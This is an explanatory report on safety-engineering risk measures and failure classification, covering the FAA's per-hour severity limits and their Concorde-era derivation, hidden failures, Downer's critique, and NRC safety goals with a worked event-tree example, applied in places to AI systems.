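# Quantitative risk measures and failure classification for safety-critical AI

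## What do safety engineers mean by hazard, failure, severity and risk?

Safety engineering is the discipline of keeping machines from harming people, property or the environment. It uses quantitative risk measures, which are numbers that express how often a system causes, or may cause, harm of a given seriousness. It also uses failure classification, which means listing the ways a system can go wrong and sorting them, preferably before anyone uses the system. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on both for decades. AI developers and regulators now use this vocabulary, often loosely, for driving software and for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticizes AI writers for using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although each word has its own meaning in the field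 it came from.

Automatic emergency braking in cars illustrates most of these terms. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road vehicles in the US, requires it on light vehicles under its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Sensors monitor the road, and the system brakes when a crash is imminent. It can hurt people by failing to brake when it should or by braking when it should not.

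### From hazard to risk

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. For the self-braking car, one hazard is a sudden, unwanted slowing with other traffic close behind. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, a study for NHTSA, list unintended deceleration among nine hazards of an ordinary braking system. A hazard does not always cause harm, since the driver behind may stop in time. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, stress that hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so braking software is safe or unsafe only in the context of a car and a road. They point out that US regulators, for the same reason, certify airplanes, engines and propellers but never software on its own.

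Suppose an engineer forgets that low sun can cast a bridge's shadow across the lane. That is an error, meaning a mistake by a person. It leaves a fault in the car, which is a defect in the software or, in a system that learned from data, a gap in the training examples. The fault may have no effect for years, until the car reaches such a shadow, registers it as an obstacle and brakes hard. That is a failure, because the function no longer works as intended. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft design in the United States, counts both loss of a function and malfunction as failures in its guidance on aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In the FAA's usage, errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves.

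Other fields use "error" differently. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues say that a fault comes first and produces an error, which they define as a wrong internal state. In the car example, the error is the phantom obstacle in the car's memory, and many such errors never affect the brakes. Khlaaf follows a standard that uses the word for both human mistakes and wrong states. From here on, this report uses the FAA's sense, which is the plainest.

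A failure mode is a specific way a part or function can fail. Emergency braking, for example, can come too late, too weakly, not at all, or when it isn't needed. Aviation adds the term failure condition for the effect of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and the people in or near it, taking into account the phase of flight, the weather and outside events. For a car, a rough equivalent would be "unwanted hard braking at motorway speed in dense traffic".

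Severity is how bad the effect is. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Catastrophic means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. "Hazardous" here names only the second-worst class, not everything that involves a hazard.

Risk is the probability of a harm taken together with its severity. Engineers commonly plot the two on a grid called a risk matrix. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 post by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how this is done. Assessors round probabilities to the nearest power of ten and sort injuries into categories that run from first aid to fatality. They can multiply a financial loss by its probability to get an expected loss, but they usually don't do this for injuries. Khlaaf describes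 the resulting risk index as a product of probability and severity, but her table only pairs them, so "2B" means a critical severity with a probable frequency. A team can use such a table to decide what to fix first, but can't add up its cells to get the total risk of a system.

A system can also cause harm without malfunctioning. Suppose a car's specification calls for braking at any object above a certain size, and the car stops dead for a drifting plastic sheet. Every part worked as specified. Functional safety, carmakers' main process for electronic systems, covers only hazards that arise from malfunctions, according to Becker, Nasser and Brewer's *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (2020). Khlaaf objects to this limit because a system can do harm while doing exactly what its makers intended. Avižienis and colleagues would still call the unnecessary stop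 a failure, because the specification misdescribed what the function was for. The dispute matters more for learned systems, where engineers supply examples and may never write down in full what should count as an obstacle.

### Random and systematic failures

A random failure comes from wear or chance, such as when a brake-pressure sensor corrodes or radiation disrupts a chip. Engineers can measure how often this happens because they can observe many copies of the same part. If a supplier runs 10,000 sensors for 1,000 hours each and five fail, the rate is about five failures in ten million hours, and the next batch from the same line should fail at a similar rate.

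Braking at the shadow under the bridge is the other kind of failure, a systematic one. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in requirements, design or training, and it recurs whenever its trigger recurs, so every car with that software will brake at that shadow. Khlaaf quotes the definition in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which says the cause of such a failure "can only be eliminated by a change of the design" or of something similar, such as documentation. ISO, which publishes the standard, says it covers both kinds of failure.

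Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. The same is true of learned models. Khlaaf notes an added difficulty with these models, because their design determines how they learn but not what they will learn. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers normally verify a system by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which they can rarely do for learned behaviour.

Systematic failures still have a frequency. The car fails as often as it meets the trigger, which depends on where and when people drive it, so a rate measured on sunny roads in one country may be useless in another. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a harmful answer on one run and a harmless one on the next. These failures are systematic even though they look random, because no component has broken, every copy of the model has the same tendency, and replacing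 one copy with another repairs nothing.

The distinction also determines whether backups help. Two sensors that each fail on one trip in 10,000 will both fail on about one trip in 100 million, provided they fail independently. A second copy of the same braking software doesn't help in this way, because the same shadow will cause both copies to fail. This is called a common-cause failure. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. For mistakes in complex systems, where exhaustive testing may be impossible, the FAA accepts development assurance, which consists of planned checks on how engineers specify and build the system. These checks are stricter when the possible effects are worse.

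### Counting the chances to fail

A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, meaning opportunity to fail. The unit can be a flight hour, a reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), a mile or a model run, and the right choice depends on the failure. Unwanted braking can happen at any moment on the road, so miles or hours suit it. Failure to brake matters only in an emergency, so engineers prefer to use the probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that the function fails when it has to act.

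The FAA uses the average probability per flight hour, which is the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the whole life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours they fly. In practice, analysts take the probability for a typical flight and divide it by the flight's length in hours. Longer flights therefore lower the figure for a landing failure, even though each landing is just as dangerous. For example, a landing failure with a probability of four in a billion per flight has an average probability of two in a billion per hour if flights last two hours, and 0.5 in a billion if they last eight.

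"One in a billion" therefore means little without a unit. The table shows that figure in three units, using invented round numbers for fleet sizes, flying hours and run lengths.

| Unit | Length of one unit | One in a billion per hour, converted to this unit | Units in a year | Events a year at one in a billion per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight hour | 1 hour | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 million (1,000 aircraft at 3,000 hours) | 0.003 |
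| Reactor-year | 8,760 hours | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 400 (400 reactors) | 0.0000004 |
| Model run | 30 seconds | 8.3 × 10⁻¹² | 36.5 billion (100 million runs a day) | 36.5 |

At a rate of one event per billion units, the aircraft fleet would have one event in about 330 years, and the model service would have one every ten days. To match the aircraft's rate per hour, the model could fail no more than about eight times in a trillion runs. At that rate, the service would still average 0.3 events a year, a hundred times the fleet's figure, because it runs for a hundred times as many hours. These figures hold only if danger builds up evenly over time. A damaged reactor core, a lost airplane and a harmful answer are also different harms, so a fair comparison has to match severity as well as units.

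"Exposure" has two other meanings in safety engineering. In ISO 26262, it is the likelihood that a vehicle is in a particular situation, such as heavy rain, when a hazard occurs. The FAA's "exposure time" is the interval between one confirmation that an item is working and the next.

### Limits, goals and estimates

The same number can be used as a limit, a goal or an estimate. A limit is a value that a system must not exceed. A goal is a value that designers aim for but may miss without breaking a rule. An estimate is the result of an analysis, and it is only as reliable as its assumptions and data. All three differ from the record of what actually happened.

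In crewed spaceflight, the accepted risk is well below the actual failure rate. According to the MIRI post, NASA accepts at most a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, while the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100. The failure rate is an average over past missions and the limit applies to the next one, so the gap does not prove that any particular mission exceeded the limit. Still, it is unwise to quote the limit as a measure of the actual danger.

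The binding US aviation rule requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", without giving a number. The familiar one-in-a-billion figure comes from the FAA's guidance, which presents such numbers as guidelines. A calculated value that meets them is some evidence of compliance, though not necessarily enough. In the automotive standard ISO 26262, a "safety goal" is a top-level requirement rather than an aspiration, so a car that misses it has a defect.

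### The order of work

Safety engineers first identify the harms that a function could cause in its setting and rank them by severity. They then use the severity of each failure condition's effects to set its maximum allowable probability, as set out in the FAA's guidance. They design the system only after setting this limit, and gather evidence that the design meets it. If they designed the system first, they would be strongly tempted to accept whatever probability it achieved.

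The brake study by Becker and colleagues applies the sequence to a car, before any specific design existed. The team defined the system's boundary, identified nine hazards and graded each one. Under ISO 26262, the grade depends on severity, the likelihood of being in the dangerous situation, and controllability, which is how easily a driver or someone else can avert the harm. The grade is an integrity level from A to D, or no special level, and it determines how strict the later requirements are. The team wrote eight safety goals from the graded hazards and, after further analysis, 198 detailed requirements.

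In real projects, engineers often have to return to earlier steps of the analysis because a safeguard can introduce new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system added to protect an aircraft's electronics. The new system can fail in its own ways, so it needs its own analysis. They divide the work into eight steps, from describing the environment to writing an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to operate. In their account, accidents of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that missed a hazard or handled it badly, and none has come from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements. This is discouraging for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many different products incorporate, because their developers typically do not know the environment in which the model will run. Bloomfield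 and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application must carry out the early steps.

### Severity classes and failure modes

People who ask for "failure categories" may mean severity classes or failure modes. Severity classes are a few broad groups based on a failure's effect, while the many failure modes describe how a failure comes about. A leaking brake line, a dead sensor and software that misses a pedestrian are separate failure modes with different remedies, but each could cause the same fatal collision and so belong to the same severity class.

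The same failure mode can also differ in severity from one situation to another. Sudden braking that only jolts belted passengers in a car can throw people to the floor of a city bus, where, as Becker and colleagues point out in their bus study, many passengers stand. Methods for finding failure modes therefore have to consider each mode in each relevant situation.

Some severity schemes mix outcomes with behaviours. In Khlaaf's severity table for AI models, the worst class is defined mostly by outcome (death, permanent total disability, major loss of assets). The class below it lists kinds of behaviour, namely incitement, manipulation, radicalization and discrimination. A case of incitement that ends in a death fits both classes, so an assessor has to decide whether to classify it by the behaviour or by the outcome.

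Five severity classes can cover every possible outcome, including those nobody has thought of, because any accident that kills two people is catastrophic whatever caused it. But a list of failure modes can't be guaranteed complete, since engineers can add to it for years and still miss one, such as the shadow under the bridge.

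## Where does aviation's one-in-a-billion limit come from, and what does it demand?

Since every accident falls into some severity class, a regulator can set a limit for each class without knowing how a system will fail. US regulators do this for airliners in section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The rule gives its limits in words. *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B), the FAA's guidance on one acceptable way to comply, gives the numbers.

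### A limit for each severity class

The FAA ranks a failure condition by its effects on the airplane, on the pilots and on everyone else in or near it.

| Severity class | Typical effects | Allowed frequency in words | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers; no extra work for the pilots | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the pilots, some physical discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
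| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload; physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; pilots too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the pilots | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane; death or incapacitation of the pilots | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

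The allowed probability falls by a factor of a hundred with each step in severity from minor to catastrophic. Manufacturers need no calculation for minor conditions, because the FAA regards ordinary industry practice as good enough. The "small number" of deaths in the hazardous class can only mean one, because two deaths make a condition catastrophic.

An "extremely remote" condition may occur a few times in the combined life of all airplanes of a type, and an "extremely improbable" one should not occur at all in that time. The numerical limits roughly match these definitions. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would log 90 million hours. Over that time, a hazardous condition at its limit would occur about nine times, and a catastrophic one 0.09 times.

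In the two strictest limits, "about" means that the FAA will usually accept a result up to three times the stated value, because the underlying data are uncertain. If a failure matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA divides its probability per flight by one hour. Dividing by the length of the flight would make the failure look rarer on long routes. A landing failure with a probability of four in a billion per flight therefore counts as four in a billion per hour on any route, which exceeds the catastrophic limit even with the factor of three.

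### How regulators arrived at one in a billion

The figure comes from a short calculation that British regulators began in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The FAA sets it out in a historical appendix:

1. The regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. They roughly estimated that a tenth of these accidents came from hazards in the design of the airplane's systems. That gave all systems together an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour.
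3. They assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 systems-related failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them. Each one received 10⁻⁹ per hour.

In one line, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The third step came later. The Concorde standard capped the total probability of all catastrophic failure conditions at 10⁻⁷ but set no limit for individual conditions. Analyzing every hazard to check the total was onerous, so the British regulators gave each condition an equal share of the limit in their general airworthiness code. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 because airplanes were acquiring more safety-critical systems and it wanted to keep that growth from making catastrophic accidents more likely.

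None of the three inputs was carefully measured, and changing any of them changes the limit. The same reasoning would have given 2 × 10⁻⁹ if systems had caused a fifth of severe accidents, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ if there had been 500 catastrophic conditions. The calculation started from regulators' estimate of how often airplanes were crashing at the time, so it does not establish how much risk passengers ought to bear.

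Splitting the original cap into equal shares also introduced a weakness, because a limit on each condition controls the total only while the number of conditions stays near 100. An airplane with 300 conditions could meet every individual limit and still reach a total of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The total also depends on how analysts sort failures, because splitting one condition into five narrower ones creates five allowances. The FAA's worked example partly addresses this by adding up the probabilities of all the failure combinations that lead to the same condition before comparing the sum with 10⁻⁹.

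The FAA says it has kept the values because service experience has shown that they provide an acceptable level of safety. Their justification today is therefore much more the record of airplanes in service than the arithmetic from the 1960s. The classes have changed more than the numbers. In 1982 the FAA sorted functions into non-essential, essential and critical, and "essential" covered both major and hazardous effects. It made "hazardous" a separate class only in 2024, in line with European practice.

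### No single failure may be catastrophic

A catastrophic failure condition must meet the one-in-a-billion limit, and Section 25.1309 also forbids any single failure from causing one. Designers must assume that any one part or connection can fail during any flight, however unlikely that is. A manufacturer may not build an airliner that crashes when a particular valve fails, even if that valve fails only once in a hundred billion hours.

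This rule is older than the numerical limits, and the British regulators gave it priority over them. It protects passengers when an estimate is wrong. For example, a valve's failure rate may be calculated from a test that missed some kind of corrosion. If the valve fails, a second, independent means of control keeps the airplane flying. Duplicating a part satisfies the rule only if the copies fail independently.

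There are a few exceptions. A manufacturer may disregard a failure mode if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude without hesitation that it would not occur. The FAA does not allow manufacturers to use probabilistic methods to make that judgment, however low the resulting probability. The FAA may also accept a single failure that becomes catastrophic only in extremely remote conditions. Separate rules govern some engine and propeller failures, including engine rotors that burst and throw fragments through their casing.

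The requirements are also looser for some protective equipment. The FAA's accepted figure for a fire in a cargo compartment is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or one fire in about 29 million hours. An airplane may have only one system for detecting and suppressing such fires. A single failure that disables this system need only meet the criteria for a major failure condition, because it does harm only if a fire also breaks out.

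### Failures that nobody notices

Some failures give no sign when they happen. If a backup pump seizes, nobody may notice until the main pump stops. The FAA calls this a latent failure. While it lasts, an airplane designed with two layers of protection has only one.

The FAA illustrates the arithmetic with two failures that are catastrophic together, one of which is hidden. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hidden failure is already present, and the other failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. If the two are independent, their combined probability is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the limit. If the second failure is ten times as frequent, at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance that the hidden failure is present must fall to 10⁻⁴.

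If this multiplication were the only test, a designer could also pass it by combining a hidden failure that is present a tenth of the time with a second failure at 10⁻⁸ per hour. One flight in ten would then depend on a single part. Two further limits prevent this. The hidden failure may be present with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and the second failure may occur at no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. A pair exactly at both limits would have a combined rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, which exceeds the original limit of 10⁻⁹, so a design has to meet all three limits.

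The probability that a hidden failure is present is roughly its failure rate multiplied by the time between checks. In one of the FAA's worked cases, the hidden failure has a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and is checked for every 1,000 hours, which gives a probability of 4 × 10⁻³. The other failure in the pair has a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ over a flight of two and a half hours. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the one-in-a-billion limit. The FAA still marks the pair as non-compliant because the hidden failure is present too often. Checking every 250 hours would reduce its probability to 1 in 1,000, although the FAA prefers automatic monitoring to scheduled inspections.

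The FAA added these extra limits in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an amendment that took effect in September 2024. It acted because system failures had caused accidents and incidents, some of them partly because its design standards did too little to control hidden failures. Under its earlier rules, the FAA could certify an airplane that was one further failure away from catastrophe without anyone knowing. For decades, the one-in-a-billion figure was in use without any separate limit on how long an airplane could fly in this condition. An advisory group had recommended consistent criteria in 2010, and European regulators adopted them in January 2020.

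### Why software has no failure rate

All these calculations need failure rates, but nobody can supply one for an undiscovered programming mistake. Engineers would have to know what triggers the mistake to estimate how often it will cause a failure, and if they knew that, they would correct it. Exhaustive testing would find the mistake, but the FAA notes that engineers may be unable to determine every state of a complex system, or there may be too many to test.

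This is why the FAA accepts development assurance in place of a failure rate. Engineers write down all the requirements, including those that arise because systems interact. They check that the requirements are complete and correct, and then verify that the design meets them and keeps faults from spreading. Two industry standards organize most of this work. ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE, covers the airplane and its systems. DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, covers software and has five levels that match the severity classes:

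- Level A: catastrophic
- Level B: hazardous
- Level C: major
- Level D: minor
- Level E: no safety effect

A level describes how thoroughly engineers must check the software. It doesn't measure how often the software fails, and no formula converts Level A into 10⁻⁹ per hour. When a manufacturer calculates 10⁻⁹ for a flight-control computer, the figure covers its hardware. The manufacturer and the FAA rely on the checks to deal with mistakes in the program.

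Failures can be easy to classify even when the software is complex. The FAA's example is equipment that predicts windshear, an abrupt change in wind speed or direction. Its failures are false alerts, misleading information and the loss of predictions, and an analyst can rank those effects without reading the code. The ranking determines both the numerical limit and the amount of checking, so a wrong classification weakens both safeguards. The method also assumes that engineers can write down what the software should do and trace it into the design, which is difficult when the software learned its behavior from data.

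### What the numbers leave out

The FAA applies its figures only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, which in practice means those whose frequency analysts can estimate from data. It says the figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. A calculated value of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure condition can happen. Even for ordinary parts, failure data are seldom precise enough for an accurate estimate, so manufacturers must justify their assumptions and add a margin where they cannot check an important one.

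The analysis does not estimate a probability of human error, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often pilots or mechanics make mistakes. Specialists instead judge whether a crew would recognize a warning and could respond in time, using simulator or flight tests if necessary. If the warning is recognizable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis assumes the crew will take the corrective action satisfactorily, which amounts to giving the correct response a probability of one. This assumption became notorious after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasize clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times to them, and the 2024 guidance does so.

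The calculations also exclude sabotage and other deliberate acts, so an airplane can meet every numerical limit and still crash from a cause that nobody tried to quantify.

### Comparing the limits with the accident record

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal. IATA (2026) reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights over 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million over 2012–2016. Single years vary a good deal because fatal accidents are so few. More than three quarters of the 394 people who died on board in 2025 were in two airplanes.

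These rates are per flight, while the design limits are per hour. If an average flight lasts two and a half hours, as in the FAA's worked example, one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. That is roughly a fourteenth of the rate the British regulators started from, and slightly lower than the 10⁻⁷ they allowed for systems alone. The comparison is approximate because the regulators counted "severe" accidents, while IATA counts any accident that kills someone.

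On the same assumption, the world's airlines fly about 97 million hours a year. If every airliner had catastrophic systems failures at the full allowed rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, these failures alone would cause nearly ten catastrophes a year. From 2021 to 2025, fatal accidents from all causes averaged six a year, so airplane systems have caused fewer catastrophes than the original calculation allowed in total.

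The record provides much less evidence about any individual limit. A single failure condition with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would occur about once in ten years even if every airliner in the world had it. If only one type had it, airlines might retire the type before the condition occurred. A manufacturer whose estimate was wrong by a factor of ten could easily go a decade without any sign of the error.

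Much of the accident rate has little to do with systems design. The most common accidents in 2025 were tail strikes, landing gear events, runway excursions and damage on the ground, and airport facilities contributed to 16% of all accidents. Over five years, African airlines' jets had 5.37 accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for North Asian airlines' jets. Manufacturers sell the same jets to airlines around the world, so design certification is unlikely to explain this nearly forty-fold gap. Each figure is based on few accidents, but a difference this large points to operations, runways and maintenance.

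### Downer's argument about service experience

John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, thinks the calculations do not explain aviation's good safety record. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), he argues that no combination of tests and models could establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours for a new design. Testing a single system for a billion hours would take more than 114,000 years. Engineers therefore test parts to a much lower standard and multiply the results, assuming that backups fail independently.

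Downer sees two difficulties. The first is that a test has to resemble real service in every respect that matters, and nobody can be sure which respects those are. To check whether a jet engine can survive a collision with birds, for example, engineers fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, since thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still dispute what kind of birds to use, how many to fire, and how fast. The second difficulty is that failures may not be independent. Birds fly in flocks, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely. Such doubts are tolerable for most engineering purposes, but a claim of one failure in a billion hours leaves almost no room for them.

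Yet airliners perform about as well as the calculations predict. Downer attributes this to the fact that new airliners differ little from earlier ones. Manufacturers change designs slowly, investigate each accident in detail and apply the lessons to the next model. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after decades of use in military aircraft. Regulators can therefore judge a new airliner largely by how its predecessors performed. Cabin windows, for example, became oval after two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1954. Stress fractures had formed at the corners of their rectangular windows, a weakness that pressurization tests had failed to reveal.

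The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) supports part of this account. It describes manufacturers studying the accidents, incidents and heavy maintenance needs of earlier models before settling on a new design. The 2024 rule on hidden failures is also consistent with it, since the FAA wrote the rule in response to problems with aircraft in service.

Downer's main counterexample is Concorde, the airplane for which regulators began the one-in-a-billion calculation. Its speed required new wings, alloys and landing gear, so earlier airliners offered little guidance. The 14 that entered service made about 50,000 flights before their retirement in 2003 and had one fatal crash, near Paris in 2000. That rate is over a hundred times the current rate per flight, but one crash in 50,000 flights is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in two million and one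 in 9,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is higher than today's average, but other airliners of Concorde's era were also less safe than today's.

In his later book *Rational Accidents*, Downer extends the argument to other technologies that must not fail. He holds that errors can remain undetectable in even the most rigorous assessment, because tests and models have inherent limits.

Vincenti and Constant, two historians of technology whom Downer cites, consider such philosophical worries largely irrelevant to engineers, who want things that work and usually get them. Downer answers that this holds for most products but not for ones that must almost never fail, since ordinary success provides little evidence about failures that rare. His argument is stronger here, because a bridge or a phone can be useful even if its failure rate is uncertain by a factor of ten, while the same uncertainty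 more easily undermines a certificate that depends on 10⁻⁹.

Another objection is that aircraft designs may be less stable than Downer claims. Slayton and Spinardi found in 2016 that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composite materials as a radical innovation. If the engineers were right, airliners stayed safe through a larger change than Downer's theory seems to allow. Downer replies that the engineers' reaction shows how conservative the industry is. That reply makes his theory hard to test, because both a lack of big changes and engineers' alarm about big changes count in its favor. A fairer test would need an agreed measure of how much a design has changed.

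The FAA's own guidance also differs from Downer's account, in which the regulator claims to determine reliability from tests and models. The FAA openly accepts satisfactory service history as evidence when a new system closely resembles an older one. For a simple, conventional installation, this evidence can be enough even where failure would be catastrophic. The FAA says numbers should supplement engineering judgment and cannot replace it, but it credits the safety record to backup systems and numerical analysis as well as to judgment. Airliners have had all of these alongside long service experience, so no one can tell from the record how much each contributed.

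The calculations are useful even if nobody believes the exact result, because they show designers where two failures would be enough to cause a crash and how long one of them could stay hidden. Designers can use this to compare designs and find weak points. The calculations are much less reliable as predictions for a system with no close predecessor. Downer concludes that engineers who want similar reliability from a fundamentally different design must start almost from scratch, and he doubts that nuclear reactors, which are few and vary in design, can ever build up a comparable record.

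## How does nuclear regulation decide how safe a reactor must be?

Nuclear regulators rely more on calculation than aviation regulators do, because they have less operating experience: the world has only about 400 power reactors. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls for "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it. Congress left the definition to the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over that agency's regulatory work in the 1970s.

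### From worst-case assumptions to probabilities

At first, engineers judged the safety of US reactors by choosing a set of hypothetical accidents, making pessimistic assumptions about each one, and checking that the public would still be protected. Nuclear engineers call this approach deterministic. Regulators did not calculate how likely an accident was because too little was known about how reactors fail, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). They combined the deterministic approach with defense in depth, which means several layers of protection, such as cooling systems, a containment building and distance from cities. They did not require anyone to state how much risk remained.

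In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactors instead by both the frequency of accidents and their consequences, measured by the amount of radioactive iodine released. A small release could be acceptable at a frequency that would be intolerable for a large one.

In 1973 the US regulatory staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. They counted an accident as serious if it exposed people to more than the dose in the siting rules, 25 rem to the whole body, which is roughly forty times what an average American receives in a year. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advises the NRC, proposed the same limit but defined a serious accident as one with consequences like the crash of a mid-sized airliner. This was much more lenient, because an accident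 can exceed the siting dose without killing anyone.

Neither figure was much use until someone could calculate accident frequencies. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, supplied the first method. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that applied probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to two US plants. The team estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years and found that small leaks and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had dominated deterministic analysis.

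In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a small leak that operators misread led to a partial core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

After that accident, the advisory committee urged the NRC to adopt numerical goals, and in October 1980 it proposed a trial set. Most of the limits had two numbers, an upper one that no plant should exceed and a lower one to aim for. For large-scale melting of fuel, the committee proposed a goal of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. It doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than that, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures, so the figure partly reflected what engineers could demonstrate. For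 the same reason, the committee proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release once fuel had melted.

The committee also compared nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, which is a little over a year's output from a large reactor. For the same output from a nuclear plant, it proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. Owners would pay for improvements beyond these levels, up to $1 million for each cancer death avoided and $5 million for each early death avoided. The committee gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

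### The 1986 safety goals

The NRC tried out a version of the goals from 1983 and adopted the final policy statement in August 1986. The statement sets two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical health objectives support them:

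- **Early death:** For an average person within one mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- **Cancer:** For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Multiplying these percentages by the ordinary risks converts them into annual probabilities. If one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first objective is 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million. If one in 500 dies of cancer each year, the second is 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 500,000. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) gives these as the values in general use.

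The 0.1% figure is a judgment. The NRC chose it so that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, and said that a risk above it would not necessarily be significant.

The cancer objective limits the average risk to a person, although it is supposed to represent the risk to society. A plant at the limit would cause an expected 0.02 cancer deaths a year if 10,000 people lived within ten miles and two if a million did, yet it would meet the objective in both cases. Callan (1997), in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, reminded the Commission that Frederick Bernthal, one of the commissioners who approved the policy, had raised this problem in separate views attached to the statement.

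In the 1983 version, the NRC had also said that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than one in 10,000 per year of operation. The final statement replaced this figure with a promise to pursue "reasonable assurance" that no severe core damage accident would happen at a US plant.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Analysts draw the possibilities as an event tree, which branches at every safeguard. To get the frequency of one path, they multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path. They then add up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage.

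This example uses invented numbers. A reactor loses power from the grid once in 20 years, or 0.05 times per reactor-year. It still needs cooling after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps producing heat. Two diesel generators can power the cooling pumps, and each fails to start one time in 50. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. A steam-driven pump can then cool the core for several hours, but it fails one time in 20. If it works, grid power still has to return before the pump's batteries run out, and one time in ten it doesn't return soon enough.

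| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Grid power | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one starts | Not needed | Not needed | Core safe | 0.05 × 0.9996 ≈ 0.05 |
| Both fail | Works | Returns in time | Core safe | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Both fail | Works | Returns too late | Core damage | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
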